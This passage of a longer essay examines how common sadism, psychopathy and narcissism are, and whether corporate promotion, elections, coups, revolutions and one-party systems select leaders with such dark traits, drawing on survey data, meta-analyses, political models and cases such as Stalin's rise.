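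Germany's Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, is a useful comparison because its participants did not seek out a personality test. In 2021, about 12 per cent of participants chose one of the top three points on a seven-point scale for the statement that they take revenge after a serious wrong. That is lower than both the hell and punch figures, although the wording and scale are different.

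### Anyone, or only people who deserve it?

None of the four D16 statements mentions pleasure. The hell statement refers only to "some people", so one respondent may picture a colleague and another the man who abused their child. Moshagen and colleagues took it from a scale for "Frustralia", a disregard for morality that comes from frustration, and not from a sadism scale. A believer who agrees with it is accepting enormous harm to themselves, while an atheist is using hell as a figure of speech to express strong hatred. The punch statement is about someone the respondent dislikes, and it comes from a scale for spite.

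The D16 has three items from sadism scales, but all are worded so that disagreeing indicates a darker personality. One is about discomfort with hurting people, and someone who disagrees with it may only be indifferent.

Moshagen and colleagues also tested 537 people with real money. In nine choices, each person divided points between themselves and a stranger, and could give up some of their own bonus to reduce the stranger's bonus by more. People with higher D16 scores were somewhat more willing to do this (r = .23). The researchers call the test a measure of sadism, and it has the advantage that the stranger had done nothing wrong. But the stranger lost a little money and did not suffer, and people with a strong urge to come out ahead would make the same choices.

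Excluding everyone who wants only the guilty to suffer could miss some sadists, because sadists may be quick to find people guilty. *I Like It Because It Hurts You* (Sassenrath, Keller and colleagues, 2024) examines how everyday sadism relates to blaming victims. According to *Sadistic pleasure influences victim blaming, study finds* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024), people high in sadism blamed victims more because they enjoyed the suffering and felt less empathy, and they gave less thought to information about the victim. A ruler who blames victims this way could sincerely describe almost any cruelty as punishment.

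### How common is sadism?

Between a tenth and a sixth of the D16 respondents seem to want at least one person to suffer, and the German figure on revenge is in the same range. People who would enjoy hurting anyone, including an innocent stranger, must be much rarer. If they answered honestly, nearly all of them would be among the 11.8 per cent who denied that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable, and the clearest cases would be among the 3.6 per cent who denied it strongly. Many of those people are probably only indifferent, so most likely at most a few per cent of adults are markedly sadistic. The true share could be higher if some respondents concealed their sadism, and the data don't establish a minimum. The data are even less informative about extreme sadism, such as the pleasure that some dictators reportedly took in watching torture, because none of the statements describes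 anything so severe.

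## Do companies and elections promote people with dark traits?

If countries and companies picked their leaders by lottery, perhaps 1 to 2 per cent of those leaders would be psychopaths, the same share as in the adult population. But real leaders have to want power, win it and keep it, and some lose it because they do the job badly. Each of these steps filters who ends up in power, and the resulting difference between leaders and everyone else is called a selection effect.

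A trait can help at one stage of selection and hurt at another. Someone who charms an interview panel may later alienate the colleagues whose support they need. Leaders who perform badly lose their position only where a board, a party or an electorate can remove them, and many dictators have ruined their countries and stayed in power. Most studies cover only one stage, and the people in a study who have won power may differ from others for reasons unrelated to the stage being tested.

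### How a weak correlation adds up

Suppose ambition, skill, contacts and luck combine into a score for how likely each person is to rise, and the top 0.1% of scorers become leaders. The table shows how common high levels of a dark trait would be among those leaders, depending on how strongly the trait correlates with the score.

| Correlation between trait and rising | Leaders more than 2 standard deviations above the mean | Leaders more than 3 standard deviations above the mean |
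|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.9% | 0.04% |
| 0 | 2.3% | 0.13% |
| 0.1 | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| 0.2 | 8.8% | 0.9% |
| 0.3 | 15% | 1.9% |

The top thousandth of a bell curve averages 3.37 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying this by the correlation gives the leaders' average on the trait, which is about 0.34 standard deviations above the mean at a correlation of 0.1 and about 1.0 at 0.3. Leaders still vary almost as much as other people. At a correlation of 0.3, their standard deviation on the trait is 0.96. Two standard deviations above the general mean is then only about one of their own standard deviations above their average, and 15 per cent of leaders score higher than that.

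If dark traits are uncorrelated with becoming a leader, the chance that at least one of ten successive leaders scores more than two standard deviations above the mean is 21 per cent. That chance rises to 38 per cent at a correlation of 0.1 and 80 per cent at 0.3. A correlation of 0.3 multiplies the share of leaders above two standard deviations by nearly seven, and the share above three by about fourteen.

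The calculation assumes that the trait and the score both follow bell curves, that everyone competes in a single contest, and that the trait helps by the same amount at every level. The last assumption is the weakest. If a little ruthlessness helps but a lot of it repels people, extreme scorers will be rarer among leaders than the table shows. Questionnaires create an error in the other direction, because they measure traits imperfectly and so usually make correlations look smaller than they are. At a correlation of 0.1, the share of winners more than two standard deviations above the mean rises only from 4.1 per cent when one person in a hundred wins to 6.5 per cent when one in a million does.

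### Who wants power

The most consistent evidence is that people with dark traits are more likely to want power. *Dark Triad traits are associated with self-enhancement and openness-to-change values* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a meta-analysis in which people with higher dark triad scores gave more weight to self-enhancement values, which put one's own status and success first, and less to values centred on other people's welfare. *What is malevolence?* cites a 2019 study by Houston that linked all four dark tetrad traits, especially narcissism and psychopathy, to the motivation to gain power. It also cites work by O'Reilly and Pfeffer, who found that narcissistic people are more willing to engage in office politics and think they are better at it.

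People with dark traits may have a better chance of becoming leaders in a crisis because other people hold back. Most people who feel unsure of themselves would rather follow a leader than become one. *To lead or to follow* (2023) argues that people with high dark triad scores have such a strong drive to dominate that self-doubt may not deter them. If so, a larger share of candidates would have dark traits in uncertain times, even if nobody's personality changed and voters didn't prefer ruthless leaders.

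Much of this research uses students, who may want powerful jobs but never get them. Holistic News' *The Dark Side of Leadership Is No Accident* describes a study that linked dark traits in university students to an interest in business, politics and law, but notes that such interests often do not become careers.

### How many managers are psychopaths?

For *Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010), Paul Babiak scored 203 managers, executives and other staff on the PCL-R. They worked at seven American firms where he was a consultant, and the firms had chosen all of them for management training. Eight people, or 3.9 per cent, scored 30 or more. With so few cases, the true rate among people like these could be anywhere from about 2 to 8 per cent.

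To compare the managers with the public, the researchers converted the managers' scores to the scale of the shorter PCL:SV. On that scale, 5.9 per cent of the managers reached the lenient cut-off of 13, compared with 1.2 per cent of an American community sample. Yet the average manager scored slightly lower than the average member of the public, and four in five managers scored 3 or less on the original 40-point scale. The firms seem to have chosen mostly people with low scores and a few with very high ones, whereas in the table above the whole group's scores shift upwards.

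One explanation is that companies weed out obviously difficult people but miss skilled manipulators. Another is that Babiak did all the scoring himself. A rater who has decided that someone is a psychopath may score that person high on every item, which would push people towards the two ends of the scale. Scores on his 18 items agreed very closely, as they would under either explanation. Robert Hare, who co-wrote the study, later objected to news stories that applied its 4 per cent figure to the whole financial industry. In a reply included in Truthdig's *1 in 10 Wall Streeters Is a Psychopath*, he pointed out that the sample was not random and that the figure could not be generalised to managers or CEOs.

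In 2016, headlines about CEOs made a much higher figure famous, one in five. According to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Why Supply Chain Managers Are Psychopaths*, it came from 261 people who worked in supply chain management, 21 per cent of whom had clinically significant levels of psychopathic traits. Nathan Brooks, then a doctoral student at Bond University in Australia, and his supervisor Katarina Fritzon discussed the prevalence of psychopathy in a review article that a journal published that September and retracted in June 2017.

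The article was retracted because of its wording, not its 21 per cent figure. Retraction Watch (2018) reported that a doctoral student at another university had complained that some sentences resembled her thesis. Fritzon, who had examined the thesis, said she had paraphrased it by mistake, thinking she was working from Brooks's draft. She and Brooks had since rewritten the passages and resubmitted the article. The figure therefore stands as a finding about one group of supply chain staff, but it was never evidence about CEOs.

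The same sample probably raises the average rate of psychopathy that *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* gives for people in organisations, which is 12.9 per cent. That figure pools three studies with 668 participants, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 3.2 to 24.7 per cent. The participants included procurement and supply staff and advertising workers as well as managers and executives, so many had little power over anyone. The highest rate in any of the review's samples was 21 per cent. The pooled rate for community adults was much lower, at 1.9 per cent, but Sanz-García and colleagues advise caution because the organisational figure is based on so few people.

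Disgraced executives also score high less often than their reputations suggest. Günter Stahl and his co-authors scored six CEOs involved in historic fraud cases on the PCL-R, and WU Vienna (2022) reported that all six were above the population average but below the threshold for psychopathy. Six cases chosen for their notoriety can't show how common psychopathy is among such executives, but they do show that a company can suffer an enormous fraud under someone who would not count as a psychopath.

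### Promotion and first impressions

A better way to study selection is to ask whether people with higher scores are more likely to become leaders. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Crede, 2019) combined 92 samples and found a weak positive correlation between psychopathic tendencies and becoming a leader. The correlation appeared in men but was largely absent in women. In a news release from Iowa State University (2018), Marcus Credé said that people with these tendencies were somewhat more likely to become leaders, but that nothing suggested "every executive suite is staffed by psychopaths". The researchers added that the traits could still dramatically affect who gets management jobs if organisations did not screen for them, as one would expect from the table.

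Landay and colleagues also found small but consistent curved relationships in the data. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms wrote that leaders with moderate psychopathic tendencies may be more effective than those with very strong or very weak ones. They suggested that some boldness helps a leader make hard decisions, while recklessness and nastiness produce fear. The table could therefore overstate how many extreme psychopaths reach the top, at least where companies reward effective leaders.

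*Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015) reports a correlation of .16 between narcissism and being seen as a leader, based on 18 samples and 3,131 people and corrected for measurement error. On the assumptions behind the table, with this correlation about 7 per cent of leaders would score more than two standard deviations above the mean on narcissism, three times the share in the population.

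Two-thirds of those samples consisted of undergraduates, and in most of the research, people held a group discussion with no appointed leader and then rated who had led. The raters often barely knew each other. The correlation was .18 when they had known the person for less than a week and .09 when they had known them for longer. The difference could be chance, because only five samples covered longer acquaintance, but it fits a 1998 study by Paulhus in which groups met for several weeks. Members first described the narcissists among them as confident and entertaining, but by the end they described them as hostile, arrogant and cold.

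Grijalva and colleagues found a correlation of .16 between narcissism and becoming a leader, and attributed all of it to extraversion, the tendency to be outgoing, assertive and energetic. Narcissism correlated with extraversion at .55, and extraversion correlated with becoming a leader at .33. If narcissists became leaders more often only because they were extraverted, narcissism and becoming a leader should correlate at .55 × .33, or about .18, slightly more than the actual correlation. Narcissism therefore seems to give no advantage among people who are equally extraverted.

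A group that picks outgoing leaders will end up with more narcissists in charge than a group that picks at random, even if it didn't intend to choose narcissists. The distinction between choosing people for being outgoing and choosing them for narcissism still matters to anyone deciding what to reward.

### A fourteen-year test

Studies that measure personality and rank at the same time can't show whether dark traits help people rise or power makes people more selfish. Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020), in *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative)*, avoided this problem by using personality questionnaires that American undergraduates and business students had filled in before their careers began. They contacted the same people in 2018, about 14 years later on average. One study followed 457 people and a second followed another 214.

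The researchers combined three measures of power: influence over decisions, control over subordinates, and rank in the hierarchy. In the second study, 540 co-workers also rated the participants' influence, and their ratings agreed well with the participants' own.

Disagreeable people had not gained more power than others. The standardised coefficients for disagreeableness, which can be read roughly as correlations, were .045 in the first study and .020 in the second, compared with .25 and .24 for extraversion. Disagreeableness made no difference for men or women, in large or small organisations, or in workplaces with an aggressive culture. Moderately disagreeable people did no better than those at either extreme.

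The second study suggests why. Participants who had been disagreeable as students were more likely to intimidate their colleagues, and intimidation was correlated with having more power (r = .21). But they were also less likely to be generous and helpful, and helpfulness was more strongly correlated with power (r = .36), so the two effects cancelled out.

Anderson and colleagues concluded that being a jerk does not help people gain power, but it did not stop them either. Companies gave power to selfish and deceitful people at about the same rate as to kind ones, so their choices offered no more protection than a lottery would. The researchers also cite evidence that disagreeable leaders abuse staff and damage their organisations.

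The findings also don't rule out an advantage large enough to matter at the very top. In the first study, the 95 per cent interval ran from −.04 to .14. By the calculation behind the table, that range implies that between 1.6 and 6 per cent of leaders score more than two standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.3 per cent of the population. The participants were about 38 on average and had attended selective universities, and few can have reached a position that only one person in a thousand attains. Disagreeableness covers quarrelsomeness as well as callousness, so the findings may not hold for a calm and charming manipulator. Such a person might score as fairly agreeable on a questionnaire and would avoid the open hostility that lost the disagreeable participants their allies.

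The business evidence supports a small advantage for narcissists and for men with psychopathic tendencies, with a correlation between zero and .2. It does not support the idea that psychopaths run corporations. The advantage is clearest where people choose leaders they have known only briefly.

### Doing the job badly and keeping it

Dark traits do little to improve performance and often harm it. In the Babiak study, people with higher PCL-R scores got better ratings for communication (r = .33), strategic thinking (.30) and creativity (.27), but much worse ones for teamwork (−.71) and management style (−.49). They also got worse formal appraisals from their bosses (−.41). These results may be partly circular, because Babiak had interviewed many of the participants' bosses, colleagues and subordinates before scoring the participants, and those who complained to him about a manager probably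 also rated that manager poorly.

Larger studies have found similar results. Grijalva and colleagues found almost no correlation between narcissism and effective leadership as rated by supervisors (.04) or co-workers (.02), but a correlation of .29 when leaders rated themselves. *Narcissism and Destructive Leadership* (2025), a Virginia Tech meta-analysis of 24 samples with 5,498 people, found a correlation of .44 between a leader's narcissism and destructive leadership. Roth and Klehe (2025), in *The Enemy Within One's Own Ranks*, examined psychopathy and behaviour at work in 166 samples with 49,350 people. PsyPost reported the outcome under the headline *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance*.

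There is little evidence that companies demote people with dark traits. Babiak and colleagues found no correlation between PCL-R scores and rank (r = .02), and high scorers were as likely as anyone else to be on the firms' lists of future leaders. Of the nine people who scored 25 or more, two were vice-presidents and two were directors, despite their poor appraisals. Credé and his co-authors suggest that victims of an abusive boss often change jobs without reporting the abuse, so the boss is rarely punished.

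Hardly anyone has directly studied whether dark traits help people hold on to power. Anderson and colleagues left the question open. *What is malevolence?* also finds little direct evidence, though it cites several studies that link dark traits to career success. Durham University's *Professor Susanne Braun explores the dark side of leadership* (2026) describes a recent collection of seven articles on dark traits in leaders, including one on the fear of losing power. The collection's overall message is that such traits can help people advance by making them look confident and decisive, but that this success has hidden downsides.

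### Who stands for election

Politics may reward these traits differently from business. Cameron Anderson told Medical Xpress (2020) that his findings do not directly cover elections, but he expected disagreeable politicians to have trouble keeping the alliances they need. But most voters never meet the candidates. If narcissists impress strangers more than they impress people who know them well, they should do better in a mass election than before a party committee whose members have worked with them for years.

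Surveys of ordinary people suggest that narcissists are more drawn to political office. *The Power of the Dark Side* (Blais and Pruysers, 2017) found that narcissism was associated with political ambition. Candidates for German state parliaments, who had gone beyond ambition and won a place on the ballot, scored higher than students on the Dark Factor. The gap between the candidates and the general public may be even wider, because students have higher rates of psychopathy than other adults and politicians have a strong reason to make themselves look good. However, the candidates answered only six questions, so the gap may partly reflect which questions the researchers chose.

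Register data from Sweden give a more favourable picture of who enters politics. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), by Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues, covers every municipal politician and member of parliament in the country. For men, it uses scores from compulsory military testing at about age 18, long before most of them entered politics. The tests included a cognitive exam and an interview in which a psychologist judged the conscript's capacity for leadership. Politicians scored clearly higher than the population on both. They also outscored their own siblings, so a privileged upbringing does not explain the result. They came from all social classes in roughly equal proportion.

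The Swedish study is better evidence than any survey of volunteers, because it covers everyone and nobody was answering a questionnaire about politics. However, it did not measure dark traits. The psychologists looked for emotional stability, initiative and a sense of responsibility, so the study suggests that Swedish parties pass over impulsive and erratic people. A callous man with good self-control could still have done well in the interview.

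### Expert ratings of candidates

Party leaders and presidential candidates rarely fill in personality tests, so researchers ask experts to rate them. Alessandro Nai, a political scientist at the University of Amsterdam, has surveyed scholars after national elections around the world, asking them to score their country's main candidates on the dark triad and ordinary personality traits. *What is malevolence?* cites his work among the studies that link dark traits to success in politics. In *The Peculiar Personality of Strongmen* (2020), Nai and Emre Toros found that experts rated autocrats as less agreeable than other leaders and higher on the dark triad. This comparison is weak evidence about fair elections, because autocrats often don't have to win one.

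Partisan bias could distort these ratings. Political scientists lean left on average, including those in Nai's surveys, and people tend to see bad character in politicians they oppose. If left-leaning experts give every right-wing candidate an extra half-point for narcissism, a comparison of left and right could show a difference that doesn't exist. Comparing winners and losers is safer, since the bias cancels out if each side wins about half the time. But if the right won most elections in the period studied, the winners would look darker than they were. Researchers can correct for some of this by asking experts about their own politics and comparing the ratings of those on the left and right.

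Expert ratings would contain other errors even if every expert were neutral. The experts have seldom met the candidates, so they are rating a public performance. A candidate who runs an aggressive campaign will look disagreeable even if the aggression was a consultant's idea. Because the experts follow the same news, they can agree closely and all be wrong. They also usually know who won, and a victory can make arrogance look like confidence. Their ratings are therefore reasonable evidence about which public image succeeds with voters, but weak evidence about a candidate's actual personality.

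Neuroscience News' *Dark Personality Traits in Politicians Fuel Political Polarization* reports a University of Amsterdam study in which citizens were more hostile to the other side when the politicians they supported had darker personalities. The traits of opposing politicians showed no such link. If leaders' conduct causes this hostility, the hostility could help them keep power, because voters who loathe the other side are unlikely to switch to it. But the hostility may equally come first and lead voters to prefer aggressive leaders.

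### Ratings of American presidents

Scott Lilienfeld and colleagues, in *Fearless Dominance and the U.S. Presidency* (2012), estimated two components of psychopathy in the 42 presidents up to George W. Bush, using personality ratings by biographers and other experts on each man. Most of these presidents were long dead, which should reduce partisan bias in the ratings. Fearless dominance, or boldness, was associated with better ratings from historians for overall performance, persuasiveness and crisis management. Impulsive antisociality was mostly unrelated to historians' ratings, but it was associated with impeachment resolutions in Congress and with tolerating unethical behaviour by subordinates.

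Boldness is the least sinister part of psychopathy, and some psychologists doubt that it belongs there, since a brave and self-assured person can also be kind. The study is therefore weak evidence that voters or historians favor psychopaths. Biographers may also overstate how bold successful presidents were. A separate group of historians judged the presidents' performance, but they would have known the same stories.

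Ashley Watts, Lilienfeld and others applied the same method to narcissism in *The Double-Edged Sword of Grandiose Narcissism* (2013). They estimated that presidents were more grandiose than the general population and had become more so over time, although it is hard to compare experts' ratings of presidents with ordinary people's test scores. More grandiose presidents ranked higher for overall greatness in polls of historians, but they also faced more impeachment resolutions and were more prone to cheating and bending rules.

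Most of these results concern performance in office, because all 42 men were already president. The one result about winning elections is that grandiose presidents were more likely to have won the popular vote. The study did not rate defeated candidates, so it can't show whether narcissists beat less narcissistic opponents. With only 42 presidents, a few unusual elections could also change the result.

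## What kind of ruler do coups, revolutions and one-party systems select?

Psychologists have almost never measured a dictator's personality before he took power, and many of the colleagues who could have described the young Stalin, Mao or Saddam Hussein died or were too frightened to talk. The case that violent and lawless contests for power favour people with dark traits is therefore indirect, based on reasoning about what such contests reward and on records of what the winners did afterwards.

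### Why a lawless contest should reward ruthlessness

Unlike a losing election candidate, who can run again, someone who loses a coup may face prison or execution, and no court will make the winner keep a promise. Cautious people therefore tend to stay out, which leaves those who badly want power, believe fiercely in a cause or underestimate the danger. Among these, anyone who hesitates to betray an ally or kill a rival gives the other side time to act first. When Stalin died in 1953, the other Soviet leaders feared his security chief, Lavrenti Beria, more than anyone else among them. Khrushchev and others arrested him at a meeting that June, and he was dead by the end of the year.

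The winners then remove the losers, so each new round begins with the survivors of the last one, and a modest advantage compounds. Suppose 2 per cent of contenders would kill a rival without a qualm, and that they survive each round 60 per cent of the time while everyone else survives 40 per cent of the time. These ruthless contenders would make up 13 per cent of the survivors after five rounds and 54 per cent after ten.

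Swapping the two survival rates, so that ruthlessness is a handicap, would leave only 0.3 per cent of survivors ruthless after five rounds. Ruthlessness could be a handicap because plotters need allies who will trust them with their lives. In the fourteen-year study of American graduates, disagreeable people lost about as much from being unhelpful as they gained from intimidation.

Killing rivals can also endanger the killer, as the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin showed in *The Killing Game*, a model of succession. A winner who spares a defeated rival may have to fight him again. Executing the rival brings a quiet period, but if the winner later loses, his successor may be too afraid of him to show mercy. So ruthlessness should help a ruler most where a single defeat is fatal anyway.

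### How a dictator escapes his allies

Dictators depend on allies who can remove them. *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (Svolik, 2009) models this relationship as a bargain backed by force. By Svolik's count, 303 dictators lost power by unconstitutional means in the decades after the Second World War. Insiders removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings removed 32.

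In the model, the dictator is always tempted to take more power than he agreed to, and his allies deter him by threatening a coup. Suppose an ally's position is worth 4 units after the dictator breaks the bargain, 8 after a successful coup, and nothing after a failed one. The ally should then join a coup if its chance of success is above 50 per cent. If the chance is 60 per cent, a sensible dictator keeps the bargain.

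A dictator's allies can't see everything he does. He may quietly replace a garrison commander or take over a ministry's budget, and each step that goes unpunished makes a coup less likely to succeed. Once the chance of success falls to 40 per cent, his allies are better off doing nothing, and he can take still more power. Svolik calls the early stage a contested dictatorship and the later one an established dictatorship.

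In this model, any self-interested ruler would take as much power as he could get away with, so a power grab is poor evidence of unusual malevolence. Character still has some effect, because a ruler who felt bound by his promises would pass up some opportunities, while a reckless one would move too early and provoke a coup.

In *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz use historical data to score each dictatorship in each year on eight indicators of personal rule, such as whether the leader personally controls the security service and gives people high office for their loyalty to him. They argue that how far a leader concentrates power in his own hands depends largely on the group that seized it. Members of a group that was already united and disciplined can act together against him, but if the group was divided, he can bargain with the factions separately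 and play them off against each other. The index covers a ruler's conduct but not his personality.

Parties and committees can slow the process. Boix and Svolik (2009) point out that even dictatorships without a legislature or a party often keep a ruling council or politburo that may restrain the ruler. Magaloni (2008) argues in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* that dictators have a reason to accept such limits. If a party controls access to political posts and its members expect it to last, ambitious people can wait their turn instead of plotting, so the ruler gains some safety in exchange for some freedom.

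These limits don't always hold. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik contrasts Saddam Hussein's decades of personal rule with the regular, institutionalised leadership changes in contemporary China. He was writing before China abolished its presidential term limit in 2018.

### Loyal deputies and competent ones

A ruler who fears his inner circle has reason to prefer mediocre deputies. In *Dictators and Their Viziers*, Egorov and Sonin modelled a dictator who must appoint a deputy, knowing that plotters will try to recruit him. Suppose two plots in ten would succeed. A clever deputy can tell which two, so he joins one of them and brings the dictator down. A mediocre deputy can't tell, and joining a plot at random would succeed only one time in five and probably get him killed otherwise. He therefore stays loyal unless the reward for a successful plot is worth more than five times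 his present job.

The dictator can't simply outbid the plotters, because he can only pay a reward if he survives. Weak and threatened rulers therefore tend to choose mediocre deputies, while secure rulers can risk choosing talented ones. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of the two economists behind the model called it a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for precise forecasts. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach describes it as the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence, and is working with two colleagues on a theory in which the deputy can try to take the dictator's place.

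The next ruler usually comes from the previous ruler's inner circle. A founder who fought his way to power may fill that circle with people chosen for obedience, so the second generation of leaders in a one-party state can be quite unlike the first. Loyalty is also easy to fake. Khrushchev praised Stalin extravagantly and took part in his purges, then denounced him in 1956, three years after Stalin's death.

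### Revolutionaries and coup leaders

If violent contests select unusual people, their winners should behave differently in office from other rulers. *Measuring Revolution* (Colgan 2012) presents a dataset of revolutionary governments and leaders from 1945 to 2004. It counts a leader as revolutionary if he came to power through armed force or mass demonstrations and then made dramatic changes in at least three of seven areas, such as property ownership, official ideology or the relationship between religion and the state. Colgan found that revolutionary leaders tend to be younger than other leaders, stay in office longer and get into more international conflicts.

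In 2013 Colgan argued that selection explains much of the last finding. Revolutions usually fail, so people who dislike risk seldom start them, and those who win tend to be risk-takers who want to overturn the existing order. In *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict* (2015), Colgan and Jessica Weeks added that a revolution is significantly more likely to lead to international conflict if it ends in a personal dictatorship rather than another form of government. Aggressive leaders seem to be most dangerous when no institution can punish them.

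The clearest numbers are on violence within a ruler's own country. Kim (2016), in *Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing*, used Colgan's data on 162 countries from 1955 to 2004 and looked for the first year of each genocide or politicide (the mass killing of political opponents).

| How the leader came to power | New mass killings per 100 years in office |
|---|---|
| Regular procedures | 0.3 |
| Coup or other irregular route, without a revolution | 0.8 |
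| Revolution | about 2 |

Revolutionary leaders accounted for 13 per cent of the country-years and 18 of the 41 mass killings, or 44 per cent. Their countries were also more prone to war and upheaval, so Kim adjusted for armed conflict, political instability, income, type of regime and ethnic divisions. The estimated risk of a mass killing was then 1.3 per cent a year under a revolutionary leader and 0.3 per cent under anyone else. Over ten years in office, the risk is about 12 per cent for a revolutionary leader and 3 per cent for others.

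The risk extended beyond the chaos just after a revolution. It rose again after about six years in office, by which time most leaders who lost power early were already gone. About 40 per cent of revolutionary leaders lost power within five years, compared with about 70 per cent of others.

Coup leaders did not differ significantly from leaders who took office by regular means. Kim suggests that army officers avoid fights that could split the army, so many coups are short and bloodless, and that coup leaders seldom want to remake society. The lack of a significant difference counts against the idea that any lawless route to power selects killers. However, the estimate is imprecise, and coup leaders could have anywhere from less than half to nearly four times the odds of regular leaders.

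Revolutionary leaders' extra risk came mostly from those with an exclusionary ideology, which justifies persecuting or eliminating whole categories of people. Revolutionary leaders without such an ideology did not differ significantly from regular leaders. This suggests that revolutions are dangerous partly because they bring committed ideologues to power, whatever their other traits.

The data can't show that revolutionary leaders had dark traits. The definition of a revolutionary leader depends partly on what he did after taking power, so an officer who seized power and changed little counts as a coup leader, while one who remade the country counts as a revolutionary. Years of armed struggle also leave a leader with a loyal, disciplined organisation that will carry out a massacre, and may teach him that violence works. Kim says the study can't separate leaders' individual characteristics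 from the organisations they bring with them. Most of the 85 revolutionary leaders started no mass killing, since 18 killings can involve at most 18 of them.

In *Revolutionary Pathways*, Colgan and Lucas (2017) tried to separate the effects of revolutionary leaders from those of revolutions on other outcomes. They found that revolutions hurt economic growth for a short time, that revolutionary leaders had a long-term effect on whether their country became a target of sanctions, and that both changed the country's alliances.

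### How Stalin won

Stalin died in 1953, two years before Kim's data begin, but historians know his rise in enough detail to ask how much of it was due to his position and how much to his character.

In April 1922 the Bolshevik leadership made Stalin the party's General Secretary. He already sat on the Politburo, the small committee that decided policy, and now he also ran the office that handled appointments. It helped choose local party secretaries, who influenced which delegates went to party congresses. The congresses elected the Central Committee, which chose the Politburo and the General Secretary. The historian Robert Daniels called this loop a "circular flow of power". Anyone who controlled it for long enough could outvote better-known rivals.

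The historian James Harris thinks this account gives patronage too much weight. He argues from the party's archives that the appointments office was too overworked to place loyalists everywhere. He thinks local secretaries supported Stalin because he protected them from challenges within their own organisations. On either account, a patient administrator with ordinary morals could have risen far through this job. But the job alone was not enough to make someone a dictator. Nikolai Krestinsky and Vyacheslav Molotov had both run the same office before Stalin, and neither became one.

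Stalin also changed allies at the right moments. He joined Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev against Trotsky, then joined Nikolai Bukharin against Zinoviev and Kamenev, and in 1928 turned on Bukharin. His rivals were also willing to switch sides, but did so with less success. In 1926 Zinoviev and Kamenev allied themselves with Trotsky, whom they had spent years trying to destroy.

Stalin's colleagues were warned about his character before he became dictator. In January 1923 the dying Lenin dictated a note calling Stalin too rude for his post and suggesting that he be replaced by someone more patient, loyal and polite. Lenin was not neutral, as Stalin had recently abused Lenin's wife over the telephone. Party delegates heard the note in May 1924, but Stalin kept his job because Zinoviev and Kamenev, who feared Trotsky more, defended him.

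Stalin's office and patronage explain his victory by 1929 much better than they explain the killings that followed. His defeated rivals had recanted and had little power left, yet he had Zinoviev and Kamenev shot in 1936 and Bukharin in 1938. Khrushchev told the party in 1956 that the police had arrested and shot 98 of the 139 members and candidate members of the Central Committee elected in 1934.

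A cold but sane ruler might also have feared his inner circle, since insiders are the usual threat to a dictator. Later Soviet leaders faced the same threat but behaved differently. When Molotov and others tried and failed to remove Khrushchev in 1957, he sent them to minor posts, Molotov as ambassador to Mongolia. In 1964 Khrushchev's colleagues voted him out and gave him a pension. The contrast suggests that Stalin's character greatly increased the killing. But later leaders may also have acted with more restraint because they had lived through the terror and learned what happens when losing means death.

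### Rulers by birth or by lot

If a crown passes to the eldest child, ambition, charm and ruthlessness don't affect who gets it. Over many reigns, hereditary rulers should have roughly the same range of personalities as other people of their sex. A dynasty's founder may be an exception, and may pass on some of his traits. Suppose half of the variation in a trait is genetic, and a founder two standard deviations above the mean has children with an average partner. The children would average half a standard deviation above the mean and the grandchildren a quarter, although a childhood at a violent court could keep these averages higher.

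Nobody has properly tested what kind of ruler coups, revolutions and one-party systems select. Early in the twentieth century, Frederick Adams Woods graded European royals for intellect and virtue, based on what historians and biographers had written about them. Economists studying how well states performed have since used his grades of their monarchs' ability. But he compared royals with one another, so his grades can't show whether royals were crueller than their subjects.

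Birth also decided less than the theory assumes. The criminologist Manuel Eisner found that about 15 per cent of 1,513 European monarchs who reigned between 600 and 1800 were murdered. In the Ottoman Empire, violence selected rulers within a single family. A new sultan often had his brothers killed, and Mehmed III had nineteen strangled when he took the throne in 1595. The Ottomans later moved towards succession by the eldest male, which came closer to choosing rulers by chance.

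Modern dictators who hand power to a relative usually choose which one. Kim Jong-il, whom Althaus and Baumann list as clearly malevolent, inherited North Korea after his father chose him over other family members. His case is therefore weak evidence about selection by birth.

A true lottery for supreme power is hard to find. Classical Athens chose its council of 500 and most of its officials by lot, but it elected its generals. Even the lottery drew only on citizens who had volunteered, so it removed the advantage of being good at winning office but still selected for any traits that were more common among people who wanted it.

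### Autocrats who gave up power

Some rulers who came to power without a free election later limited their own power. Althaus and Baumann name Juan Carlos I of Spain and Mikhail Gorbachev among autocrats who seemed more benevolent than Hitler, Stalin or Mao. Franco chose Juan Carlos as his successor, and after Franco died in 1975 the king supported a change to democracy that left him with a largely ceremonial role. Gorbachev rose through the party by winning the favour of older leaders. He allowed contested elections in 1989, let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall and resigned in 1991, although Soviet troops killed civilians in Tbilisi and Vilnius while he was in charge.

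Taiwan's Chiang Ching-kuo ran the secret police for his father, Chiang Kai-shek, before inheriting power. But in 1986 he tolerated the founding of an opposition party, and in 1987 he ended 38 years of martial law.

None of these three had to kill rivals to gain power, which fits the idea that violent contests select worse rulers. But three well-known cases are no more representative than a list of tyrants.

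Jerry Rawlings of Ghana fits the idea less well. He took power in a coup in 1979, and his government had three former heads of state shot. He handed over to an elected president within months, then overthrew him at the end of 1981 and ruled without elections for another decade. Rawlings won presidential elections in 1992 and 1996, and in 2001, having reached his term limit, he handed power to the opposition.

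## Does holding power change a person?

Elections, promotions and coups can only select people for traits they already have. If power itself makes people worse, even rulers picked by lottery would become more dangerous after taking office.

If a mayor starts taking bribes in their third term, power may have corrupted them, meaning that ten years earlier they would have refused the same money even if nobody could have found out. Or power may have revealed their character by giving them more room to act on it, so that a greedy mayor steals while a generous one does more good than they could as a private citizen. Or power may simply have released them from constraints. They would always have taken bribes, but until now nobody had offered any, or a boss or an auditor would have noticed.

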